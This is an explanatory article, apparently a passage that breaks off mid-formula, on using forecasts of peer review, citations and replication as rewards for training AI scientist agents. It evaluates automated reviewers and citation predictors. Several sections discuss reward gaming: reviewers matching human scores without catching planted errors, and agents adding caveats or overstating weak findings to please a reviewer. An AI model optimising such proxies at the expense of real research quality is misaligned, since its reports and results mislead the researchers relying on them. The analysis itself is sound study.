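# Predicted research outcomes as reward for AI scientist agents

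## Predicted and observed outcomes, and how an agent is trained on them

An AI scientist agent is a language-model system that carries out part or all of a research project, including developing ideas, running experiments, analysing results and writing the paper. Developers improve such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the kinds of attempt that scored highly more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often calculate the reward in seconds by checking the answer or running the code against tests. Research rarely allows such a check. A paper's value becomes clear slowly, through peer review, citations and other people's attempts to repeat the result. Some developers have therefore begun to use another model's forecast of these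 outcomes, made as soon as the work is done, as the reward.

The wait for an observed outcome can be long, as it was for one paper written by an agent. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that writes research manuscripts. The team submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start.

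A verdict of that kind takes months. For its 2027 conference, ICLR set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026 and planned to release reviews on 5 November and decisions on 16 December, 82 days after the deadline. The previous year's schedule left 120 days between the deadline and decisions. Journals can be slower. *Nature* received the article about the AI Scientist in July 2025 and accepted it in February 2026.

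Citations take years to accumulate, so a very recent paper has few of them whatever its merits. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) counted citations in March 2026 and therefore left out every paper from after 2024.

Most published claims are never replicated, meaning tested again in new data. *Replications in Psychology Research* found the word "replication" in roughly 1.6% of all psychology publications since 1900. Only 68% of a sample of those articles were real replications, which puts the replication rate at about 1.1%. Even a programme dedicated to replication reaches few papers. SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded to test whether people and machines can forecast replication, sampled 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social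 and behavioural sciences* (2026), its researchers started replications for 198 of them and completed 164. The results appeared in April 2026.

Observed outcomes arrive too slowly to serve as rewards during training. An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the prompt to the agent's reward, and training takes many episodes. Kale and colleagues had about 35,000 research goals for training an idea generator, and they sampled four ideas at a time for each goal. One full pass through the goals would produce about 140,000 ideas, and each would need a reward before the generator could learn from it. No conference could review that many, and if the rewards were citation counts that took two years to collect, the generator would improve only once every two years. A model that predicts outcomes can score all the ideas in hours or days.

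### The outcome and the forecast

Write x for the work the agent hands in and Y for its observed outcome, meaning what actually happened to the work later. If the question is acceptance, Y is 1 or 0; if it is citations, Y is a count. Nobody knows Y when the episode ends. A predicted outcome f(x) is an estimate, made at that moment or earlier, of the average value of Y for work like x:

f(x) ≈ E[Y | x]

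A developer who rewards the agent with f(x) instead of Y is using the forecasting model as a reward model. A reward model is any model whose output serves as the reward in training another model.

There is a good statistical case for training the agent on the predicted outcome f(x) instead of the observed outcome Y. If f(x) equalled E[Y | x] exactly for everything the agent produced, the agent's average reward would be the same under both, so any change that raised one average would raise the other. The reward would also be less noisy under f(x). Suppose that papers of a certain kind have a 30% chance of acceptance. Under Y, the agent receives 1 for about three in ten of them and 0 for the rest, and the difference reflects the luck of the review process. Under f(x), it receives 0.3 every time. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) relies on this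 property in a mobile-health setting, where its algorithm learns from the estimated mean of the reward, given two intermediate measurements, because that mean varies less than the reward itself. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) calls observed outcomes delayed and noisy as rewards for forecasting agents, since a lucky guess may turn out right and a well-supported forecast wrong.

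The weak point is the condition that f be right about the agent's own work. Developers fit f to past research by people, because they know Y for that research. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, drew their training pairs from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024. Kale and colleagues fitted their reward model to about 35,000 computer-science papers and then used it to score ideas from a language model. Such a model has learned how papers by human researchers fared, given how they looked. Applying it to an agent's output assumes that machine-written work of the same appearance would fare the same, and developers cannot test that assumption with the fitting data. Often they have no Y for the agent's work either, because an idea collects no citations until somebody carries it out and publishes the result.

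What x contains also matters. Tong and colleagues' model takes a title and an abstract as input. Kale and colleagues give theirs a research goal and a description of the idea, deliberately leaving out the empirical results. A forecast from such material can reflect whether an idea sounds like the ones that succeeded, but the material doesn't show whether the experiment worked.

When outcomes are known soon enough, developers can base the reward on them instead of on predictions. *FutureWorld* (2026) is a training environment for agents that predict real-world events. It stores each attempt with the probability the agent gave, looks up what happened at a scheduled time, and then fills in the reward. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) trains research agents on tasks that have a final evaluation, which lets it compare two kinds of reward. The first uses a proxy score that the agent sees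 as it works. At each step, the agent receives any increase in its best proxy score so far, so the rewards add up to its total improvement over the starting point. The second gives the agent nothing until the end, then 1 or 0 according to a "gold" evaluation that it never sees during the episode. The proxy and the gold evaluation may rank two pieces of work differently, as may the predicted outcome f(x) and the observed outcome Y.

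### What developers do with a forecast

Developers can use a forecast to evaluate a system. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns review scores and an accept or reject decision. They used it to compare versions of the AI Scientist that ran on different underlying models. A wrong forecast in this setting misleads the developers about their system but does not change the system.

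A developer can also use forecasts for best-of-n selection, in which the agent writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest f(x). The AI Scientist has a similar step, but it judges experiments rather than predicting a paper's outcome. At the end of each experimental stage, a language model assesses all the open branches of work and chooses the most promising to continue. Best-of-n selection favours drafts that f overrates, and this bias grows with n. However, selection does not change how the agent writes its next drafts.

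Training changes the agent itself, so the features that earned a high f(x) become more common in all its later work, including work that no one scores. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write manuscripts, with rewards from a second model that has learned to imitate human review scores. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker, which generates research ideas, on the judgements of a model that predicts which of two papers will receive more citations.

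### Group relative policy optimisation

Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent answers the same prompt several times, and the reward model gives each answer a score r. Each answer's advantage is A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. The algorithm makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the changes small, it caps how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Kale and colleagues use groups of four ideas, scored from 0 to 5. If the four score 1.25, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.75, the mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is about 0.88, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and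 +1.41.

Only differences within the group count, so a forecast that overrates all four ideas by a full point does no harm. However, dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 2.49, 2.50, 2.50 and 2.51 would produce the same four advantages, even if the last hundredth of a point were pure noise in the forecast. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this side effect and a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, the agent learns less from hard questions to which only a few of its answers were right.

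As training goes on, the agent's output moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. To address this, *DeepSeekMath* explores continually retraining the reward model on the agent's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in. This is easy in mathematics, where a rule can label each new answer right or wrong. In research, the new labels would have to be observed outcomes of the agent's own papers, and the delay in getting those outcomes is what made forecasts attractive as a reward.

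### How good is a forecast?

Studies of research forecasting report their results in several measures, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases in which the predicted category was the right one | 75 correct calls on 100 papers: 75% |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the forecast picked the item with the higher outcome | The more cited paper picked in 3 of 4 pairs: 75% |
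| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Agreement between predicted and observed order, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | Four papers in the right order except that the top two have changed places: 0.8 |
| AUC | Probability that a randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance | Successes scored 0.9 and 0.4, failures 0.5 and 0.2: 3 of 4 comparisons right, 0.75 |
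| Brier score | Mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1; lower is better | 80% for a claim that replicated, 30% for one that failed: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065 |

Accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Lu and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on a set of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and a rule that rejected every paper in that set would have been right 65% of the time. They therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers called correctly and the share of rejected papers called correctly. The same rule scores 50% on that measure. A benchmark for the Brier score is 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

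The number of categories also affects how to interpret accuracy. Kale and colleagues' reward model sorts papers into five citation levels and predicts the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Its rank correlation with the observed levels is 0.756, because most of its errors are off by only one level.

Pairwise accuracy is also easy to misread. Random guessing would normally score 50%, but Tong and colleagues require consistent answers when the two papers swap places in the prompt, and one small model scored 5.3% before training. If only answers that are right in both orders count, guessing independently each time scores 25% on average, and always picking the first paper scores 0%.

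The right measure depends on the use. A developer who wants to know what share of an agent's papers would pass review needs accurate probabilities, and the Brier score penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. GRPO depends on correctly ranking a handful of answers to the same prompt. A high rank correlation across all of computer science does not guarantee this, because a model could achieve it largely by recognising popular topics, which would not help it rank four ideas on the same topic. Kale and colleagues raise this objection against Tong and colleagues, whose pairs match papers by field and year but not by research goal.

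### Four outcomes to predict

Acceptance is the decision of a conference or journal, and it is known sooner than a published paper's other outcomes. Citation counts need processing before they can serve as Y, because older papers and papers in busier fields collect more citations. Tong and colleagues address this by comparing papers from the same field and year. Kale and colleagues divide each paper's count by its age and sort the results into bands, the highest of which starts at 40 citations a year.

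Researchers usually count a replication as successful when the effect is statistically significant in the original direction. By that standard, 49.3% of the SCORE papers replicated. Across all thirteen criteria the project applied, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, so a forecaster has to know which criterion will be used. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes the program's separate attempts to predict these results with people and with machines.

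The remaining target is the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, such as whether a new training method will beat an old one. A developer who doubts the forecast can often run the experiment, so the forecast saves computing time or laboratory work more than it saves years of waiting.

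## Predicting acceptance: automated reviewers

Acceptance is the easiest of the four outcomes to collect data on. ICLR releases its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers, and Lu and colleagues describe it as the only main machine-learning conference that does. Developers of automated reviewers therefore rely heavily on ICLR papers to train and test their systems.

### How the AI Scientist's reviewer works

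The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer uses a series of prompts to have o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, review the PDF of a manuscript. The prompts give the model the role of an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and include the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference of the same rank as ICLR. The model fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. It scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, rates it overall from 1 to 10, states its confidence, and gives a preliminary decision to accept or reject.

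The system collects five of these reviews independently. The model then acts as area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews at a conference. It looks for consensus among the five, writes a meta-review and makes the final decision. Because the reviewer works from the manuscript, it cannot verify that the agent's code produced the numbers in the paper.

### The comparison with human reviewers

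Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on two sets of papers. The first set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and o4-mini's training data may have included the decisions on some of them. The second had papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. For a human benchmark, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, and treated one committee's decision as a forecast of the other's.

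| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Raw accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers that the forecast accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that the forecast rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The team concludes from the balanced accuracies that the reviewer performs on par with people, and that any contamination from training data had little effect. But a human committee rejects half the papers that the other committee accepted and seldom accepts one that the other rejected, whereas the Automated Reviewer rejects few accepted papers and accepts about half of the rejected ones. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set. The reviewer's error rates imply that it accepted about 66% of the set, and that ICLR had accepted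 about 56% of the papers it accepted.

This leniency would badly mislead a developer who wanted to know how many of an agent's papers would get into ICLR. It matters less under GRPO, which only compares an agent's answers with one another.

Lu and colleagues also point to the automated reviewer's higher F1 score, which combines the share of predicted acceptances that were correct with the share of accepted papers that were correctly predicted. The higher score is weak evidence that the automated reviewer judges papers better than humans do, because F1 depends strongly on the base rate. A rule that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61, well above the human score of 0.49, because acceptances were more common there than at NeurIPS.

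### Scores of generated papers

After this validation, the team used the reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist had written with different base models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Papers from newer models scored higher, with release date accounting for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. The reviewer rated the average paper from recent models close to the borderline for a conference workshop. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the AI Scientist with university researchers, calls the trend a scaling law and expects substantially more capable versions to follow.

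That reading assumes that a score means the same thing whichever model wrote the paper. Newer models write more fluently, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript may reward better prose even when the research is no better. The comparison with human reviewers cannot rule this out, because people wrote all the papers in it. That comparison also covers accept-or-reject decisions, whereas the trend is in numerical scores.

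### The workshop test

Human reviewers assessed papers that the AI Scientist generated for an ICLR 2025 workshop. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites papers on the limitations of deep learning, including negative results. The team gave the system this broad theme and let it produce ideas, experiments and manuscripts. People did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They picked three manuscripts whose ideas fitted the theme, whose code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whose formatting was in order. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

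One paper received an average review score of 6.33. It reported that a new form of regularisation, a constraint on a neural network during training, had failed to help the network generalise to new combinations of familiar elements. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at the meta-review, which they skipped because of the agreed withdrawal.

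The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference that year. At that rate, three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference. It found some embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher. The test shows that a generated paper can get past workshop reviewers, but three hand-picked papers are too few to show whether the Automated Reviewer can predict which ones will.

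### Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues note that general-purpose models tend to write generic, overly positive reviews. Several groups have therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to review papers. Here the reviewer is the agent, and its reward depends on how well its review matches what people wrote or decided.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, started from a model with 7 billion parameters. Before it reviews a paper, another model writes three questions about the paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work, and searches arXiv for answers. Half of the reward comes from rules. The main rule compares the model's rating ŝ with s, the average rating from the human reviewers:

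R = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

R is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the gap widens, and σ sets how fast it falls. The model loses reward if parts of the review are missing. The other half of the reward comes from a judge model, which compares the review with a reference based on existing reviews and gives 1 if it picks the new review and 0 otherwise.

Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting model on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. The mean squared error of its ratings was 2.585, or a typical error of 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. Without any review training, the same model had a typical error of 3.5 points. Supervised training on existing reviews reduced this to 1.7 points before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning improved the ordering of the papers much more than the size of the error, raising the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.335 to 0.634. However, the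 team had chosen test papers to cover the rating scale roughly evenly. In an ordinary batch of submissions, many ratings lie close together, so the correlation would probably be lower.

Two of the team's side experiments show what a model learns from a reward for matching human scores. When they skipped the supervised stage, the model learned to rate almost everything around 6. A large share of human ratings in the training data fall between 5 and 6, so a reviewer can earn a good reward without telling papers apart. When they removed the judge model and kept only the rules, the reviewer could learn to predict the score without learning to explain it, and its reviews were no better than those from supervised training.

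*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains a model that investigates a paper in steps, reading a section or looking up an item such as a table at each one. The model logs the paper's claims, its own open questions and its notes, and every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in that log. The reward has four parts: valid actions, a complete review, a judge model's rating of the criticism's technical depth and grounding, and score alignment. Score alignment is 1 − |ŝ − s| / 9, where 9 is the widest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 10.

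ProReviewer's average alignment on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026 was 0.88, meaning its scores differed from the human average by about 1.1 points. High alignment is easy to achieve on this measure. For example, a reviewer that always answered 5.5 would have an alignment of at least 0.94 on any paper with a human average between 5 and 6.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out numerical ratings, so there are no scores to compare with human ones. InternReviewer earns reward for writing reviews similar to human ones, as measured by a separate model. It also earns reward for having the right sections and length, making one or two literature searches, and citing only papers that those searches returned. Human annotators preferred its reviews to those of real reviewers in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained version's reviews in 80%.

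Su and colleagues omitted the ratings because most of those available to them were final ones, given after the authors had replied to the reviewers. A reviewer may change position during that exchange, so the final rating may not match the first review. Fang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by pairing each paper's original version with its initial scores. That gives cleaner training data, but the model then learns to predict initial scores, and the conference makes its decision later, when reviewers may have changed their scores. Fang and colleagues say that ProReviewer does not evaluate the acceptance decision.

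A close match with human scores is also weak evidence that a reviewer notices mistakes. Fang and colleagues ran several systems on 115 papers, each containing one deliberate logical error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. A system passed if its review listed the error among the weaknesses.

| Reviewer | Average gap from human score (ICLR 2026) | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 1.1 points | 27% |
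| AI Scientist-v2 reviewer | 1.5 points | 21% |
| ReviewRL (reimplementation) | 1.0 points | 17% |
| DeepReview | 1.4 points | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1.4 points | 2% |

The AI Scientist-v2 reviewer ran on a model with 397 billion parameters, and the other four on models with 8 billion. CycleReviewer and the AI Scientist-v2 reviewer come almost equally close to human scores, yet one finds ten times as many errors as the other. A model can apparently approximate the average human score from a paper's topic, writing and claimed results, without checking whether the evidence supports the claims.

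This is a serious weakness in a reward. CycleReviewer's original developers used its scores to train CycleResearcher, an agent that writes papers. An agent trained on these scores would seldom lose reward for a faulty inference, so training would do little to discourage such errors.

### How predictable is acceptance?

Automated reviewers may disagree with a conference because they judge badly, or because the conference's own decisions are partly luck. NeurIPS has measured this luck twice by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* reports that of the 166 papers that completed the process in 2014, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43 (25.9%). In 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In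 both years, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. The 2021 analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

These disagreements limit how well anyone can predict a decision. Suppose a randomly drawn committee would accept a paper with probability p. Two such committees, deciding independently, would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

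An ideal forecaster knows p for every paper but cannot know which committee the paper will get. The best strategy for raw accuracy is to predict the more likely decision each time. The forecaster is then wrong with probability m, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Written in terms of m, the probability of disagreement is 2m(1 − m). Since m is never more than one half, the factor 2(1 − m) lies between 1 and 2, and so:

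m ≤ 2m(1 − m) ≤ 2m

Averaging over all papers turns the middle term into d, the share of papers on which the committees disagree. If M is the ideal forecaster's average error rate, then M ≤ d ≤ 2M, so M lies between d/2 and d. The best possible raw accuracy therefore lies between 1 − d and 1 − d/2. That is between 77% and 88.5% for 2021, when d = 0.23, and between 74% and 87% for 2014.

NeurIPS accepted 22.7% of the papers in the 2021 experiment, so a forecaster who always predicted rejection would have been right about 77% of the time. At the lower figure for 2021, even an ideal forecaster could not beat that rule on raw accuracy.

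Two imaginary conferences illustrate the difference between the ends of the range. At one, many papers have an even chance of acceptance and the rest have no chance. At the other, nearly every paper is either likely to be accepted or likely to be rejected, with a small chance of the opposite decision.

| | Many coin tosses | A small chance of an upset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 46% have a 50% chance of acceptance; 54% have none | 13% have an 87% chance of acceptance; 87% have a 13% chance |
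| Acceptance rate | 23% | 23% |
| Disagreement between two committees | 23% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that another committee would accept | 50% | 50% |
| Best possible raw accuracy | 77% | 87% |
| Best possible balanced accuracy | 85% | 74% |

When d is 0.23, no forecaster could exceed the 87% in the table. The simple bound of 88.5% is slightly too high because it uses 2m in place of 2m(1 − m).

An experiment with two committees cannot distinguish these conferences, since both would produce the pattern that NeurIPS observed in 2021. Adding a third committee could distinguish them. Of the papers that the first two both accepted, the third would accept 50% at the coin-toss conference and 77% at the other. If NeurIPS resembles the coin-toss conference, even a perfect forecast would never give a paper more than a 50% chance of acceptance, and an agent that wrote papers as good as any the conference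 accepts would still have half of them rejected.

The table also shows why the limit on raw accuracy cannot serve as a limit on balanced accuracy. The conference that is harder to predict when measured by raw accuracy is easier when measured by balanced accuracy. Raw accuracy depends mostly on the rejected papers, because there are more of them, whereas balanced accuracy gives the accepted and rejected papers equal weight as groups. At the coin-toss conference, the best strategy for balanced accuracy is to accept every paper that has a chance. This finds all the accepted papers and correctly rejects 70% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 85% but a raw accuracy of only 77%.

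When one committee's decisions are used to predict the other's, their balanced accuracy is about 68% at both imaginary conferences, close to the 66% that Lu and colleagues report for human reviewers. (Their 73% raw accuracy for humans matches the 2021 results once the 118 withdrawn papers are left out.) An automated reviewer at 66% to 69% is thus about as good a forecaster as a single committee. But a single committee is a noisy forecaster, and the ideal one would reach 74% or 85%. An automated reviewer that matches people on this test could therefore still improve, but it is uncertain by how much, especially since the machine's figures come from ICLR and the human ones from NeurIPS.

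A similar limit applies to predicting scores. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports a correlation of 0.59 between two committees' scores. If the committees' errors are independent, predictions equal to each paper's expected score would correlate with either committee's scores at √0.59, or about 0.77. ReviewRL's 0.634 is fairly close to that limit, but its evenly spread test set made the task easier.

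### From human papers to machine-made ones

The accuracy figures for automated reviewers all come from papers written by people, and an agent's papers may have different flaws. One way to check is to submit generated papers to a conference, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance is weak evidence. A developer can easily generate and submit many papers, then report only the acceptances. A reviewer who has only a few hours may also fail to establish whether a finding is correct or new.

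Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". They took the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional credit for computing hardware, and web access. It could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

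They confidently rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, but their choices of data and experiments were unprincipled, and their conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially, then presented the negative results as substantive findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework, and saw nearly all the same failures.

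The experiment also offers a small test of automated reviewing. The researchers had told the agents to seek AI reviews of their drafts from a copy of the agent and from outside tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. This agreement between machine and expert judgements on two papers is some evidence that automated reviewing can carry over to generated work, but it is limited because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A stronger test would compare automated and expert scores on generated papers of varying quality, to see whether the automated scores rank the papers correctly.

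The human grades may also be biased. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and after months of work on the same question, they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and they have released what material they can so that other experts can judge.

When the reviewer found a flaw in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. They did this without any training on the reviewer's score. If that score were used as a reward, and adding caveats raised it, training would strengthen this habit whether or not the research improved.

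## Predicting citations

Unlike acceptance, which a handful of reviewers decide, a paper's citation count depends on everyone who later works on the subject, and it can keep rising for decades. Most papers collect few citations, while a small number collect thousands. Researchers in scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific publishing, looked for regularities in these counts long before anyone used them to train an agent.

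### How citations accumulate

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, model a paper's chance of receiving a new citation at time t after publication as a product of three factors:

chance at time t ∝ η × c(t) × P(t)

The term c(t) is the number of citations the paper already has, which is included because well-known papers attract more citations. P(t) describes ageing, which rises to a peak and then slowly falls as the paper's ideas lose their novelty. η is the paper's fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to it. The team infers fitness from the citations themselves and does not try to measure a paper's intrinsic value.

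In this model, a paper's lifetime citation count is m(e^λ − 1), where λ is its fitness relative to other papers and m is the average number of references in a new paper, set at 30. A λ of 1 gives about 52 citations and a λ of 2 gives about 192, so a modest error in estimating fitness causes a large error in the predicted count.

The team fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then forecast the next 25 years. For 93.5% of the papers, the final citation count fell within the model's range of uncertainty, though the ranges may have been too wide to be useful. According to *Science of science* (2022), three other researchers argued in 2014 that a simple prediction performs equally well, and the model's creators replied that their model captures how citations develop over time.

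An agent's new paper has no citation history to fit, so a reward model must estimate fitness from the text. Knowing the journal would help little, because Wang and colleagues found that papers from the same journal had anywhere from one citation to thousands a decade later. Early citations can also mislead, because papers with equal counts after two years had very different counts later. The papers most cited in the long run were the hardest to recognise from their early counts.

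Scientometricians use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that attract almost no attention for years before other researchers discover them. Citations to Erdős and Rényi's mathematical work on networks, for example, surged four decades after publication, when network science emerged. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) finds that the most extreme cases become important in disciplines other than their own, and that the citation models of the time could not predict them. Such cases are rare. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a paper's chance of waking from a deep sleep falls rapidly the longer the sleep lasts. A developer who collects citation counts a few years after publication will label such papers as failures, and a model trained on those labels will learn to give similar work low scores.

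### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. The model receives both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, and writes out its reasoning before picking one. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward at this stage is an observed outcome, because the citations are already on record.

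The training data consist of 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by arXiv subcategory and approximate date. Of these pairs, 83% are from physics. On 1,000 test pairs, the 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without training on the task. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show that Scientific Judge is better. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science, and Scientific Judge scored higher in mathematics and physics.

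Many of the test papers came out years before the underlying language model, so the model may have learned during its original training how they fared. For example, the judge's reasoning about Open3D, a software library from 2018, mentions wide adoption in academia and industry and more than 10,000 citations, which no forecaster could have known in 2018.

Tong and colleagues therefore also tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and it scored 83.1%. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December, after the underlying model's release, so memory of these papers' success cannot explain that result. However, the team collected the citation counts in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test so far measures how well the judge predicts rapid uptake, which is an unreliable guide to a paper's long-term influence.

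The judge's skill carries over only partly to new fields. Its accuracy on physics papers was 64.4% before training, 70.9% after training on computer-science papers alone, and 81.2% after training on all fields. Most of the improvement therefore came from papers outside computer science, mainly physics. The judge was also tested on 160 pairs of preprints from biology, a field absent from training. The fully trained judge scored 70.6%, only nine pairs better than the untrained model, even though one preprint in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other.

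### A score for a single idea

Kale and colleagues' reward model scores one idea for a given research goal instead of comparing two papers. They used a language model to extract the goal and the idea from each computer-science paper, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the paper's citation level. The boundaries between the five levels lie at about 0.3, 5, 15 and 40 citations per year.

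On 7,496 test papers, the trained 8-billion-parameter model chose the exact level 48.0% of the time and came within one level 90.6% of the time. Always choosing the middle level would come within one level for 62% of these papers, so the model's rank correlation of 0.756 is stronger evidence of its accuracy. Before training, its rank correlation was only 0.065, and it put most papers in the second-highest level. GPT-5, which was not trained on the task, reached 0.402.

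The training and test papers cover the same years, 2010 to 2024. When the model scores a test paper from 2015, it has already learned from later papers which subjects became popular. When a developer uses it to score an agent's new idea, no later papers exist yet, so the model may do worse in use than in this test.

### MIRAI

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) avoids most of this hindsight. It uses an existing language model to convert a paper's title and abstract into 4,096 numbers that represent the text's meaning. A small neural network then uses these numbers and the publication date to predict how many citations the paper will have from other arXiv papers after each of its first five years.

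To test five-year forecasts, Li and Jacobson trained the network on citations available by April 2021 and applied it to papers from the first months of that year. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.619 with the actual counts. The predictions may still benefit from some hindsight, because the model that converts the text is from 2025.

They also tried to predict PageRank, a measure of influence that gives more weight to citations from influential papers. The rank correlation was only 0.469. Apparently, it is easier to predict from a paper's text how often it will be cited than how influential the citing papers will be.

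Another test used 62,555 papers from early 2024 and their citations over two years. MIRAI's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.581 with the actual citations, against 0.336 for GPT-4o and 0.305 for Hermes 3, an open model. Li and Jacobson chose these older models because their training data ended before the test papers appeared. The 5% of papers that MIRAI ranked highest received 36.7% of all citations.

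MIRAI's forecasts became less accurate for papers from 2020 to 2023. Li and Jacobson attribute this to the rapid growth of computer science on arXiv, which made new papers less like the ones the network had learned from. A developer who kept using citation forecasts as a reward would need to retrain the forecasting model regularly.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

| | Scientific Judge | Kale and colleagues' reward model | MIRAI |
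|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Titles, abstracts and dates of two papers | A research goal and an idea, without results | Title, abstract and date of one paper |
| Prediction | Which paper has more citations | One of five levels of citations per year | Number of citations after five years |
| Test papers | Pairs with a clear citation gap | Nearly equal numbers from each level | arXiv papers from early 2021 |
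| Are the test papers newer than the training papers? | Only in the 2025 test | No | Yes |
| Result | 82.7% of pairs (83.1% in the 2025 test) | 48.0% exact; rank correlation 0.756 | Rank correlation 0.619 |

Tong and colleagues kept a pair for the main test only if one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Such pairs are easier to judge than pairs picked at random. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If predictions and outcomes followed a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a rank correlation of ρ would correspond to this accuracy on random pairs:

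accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

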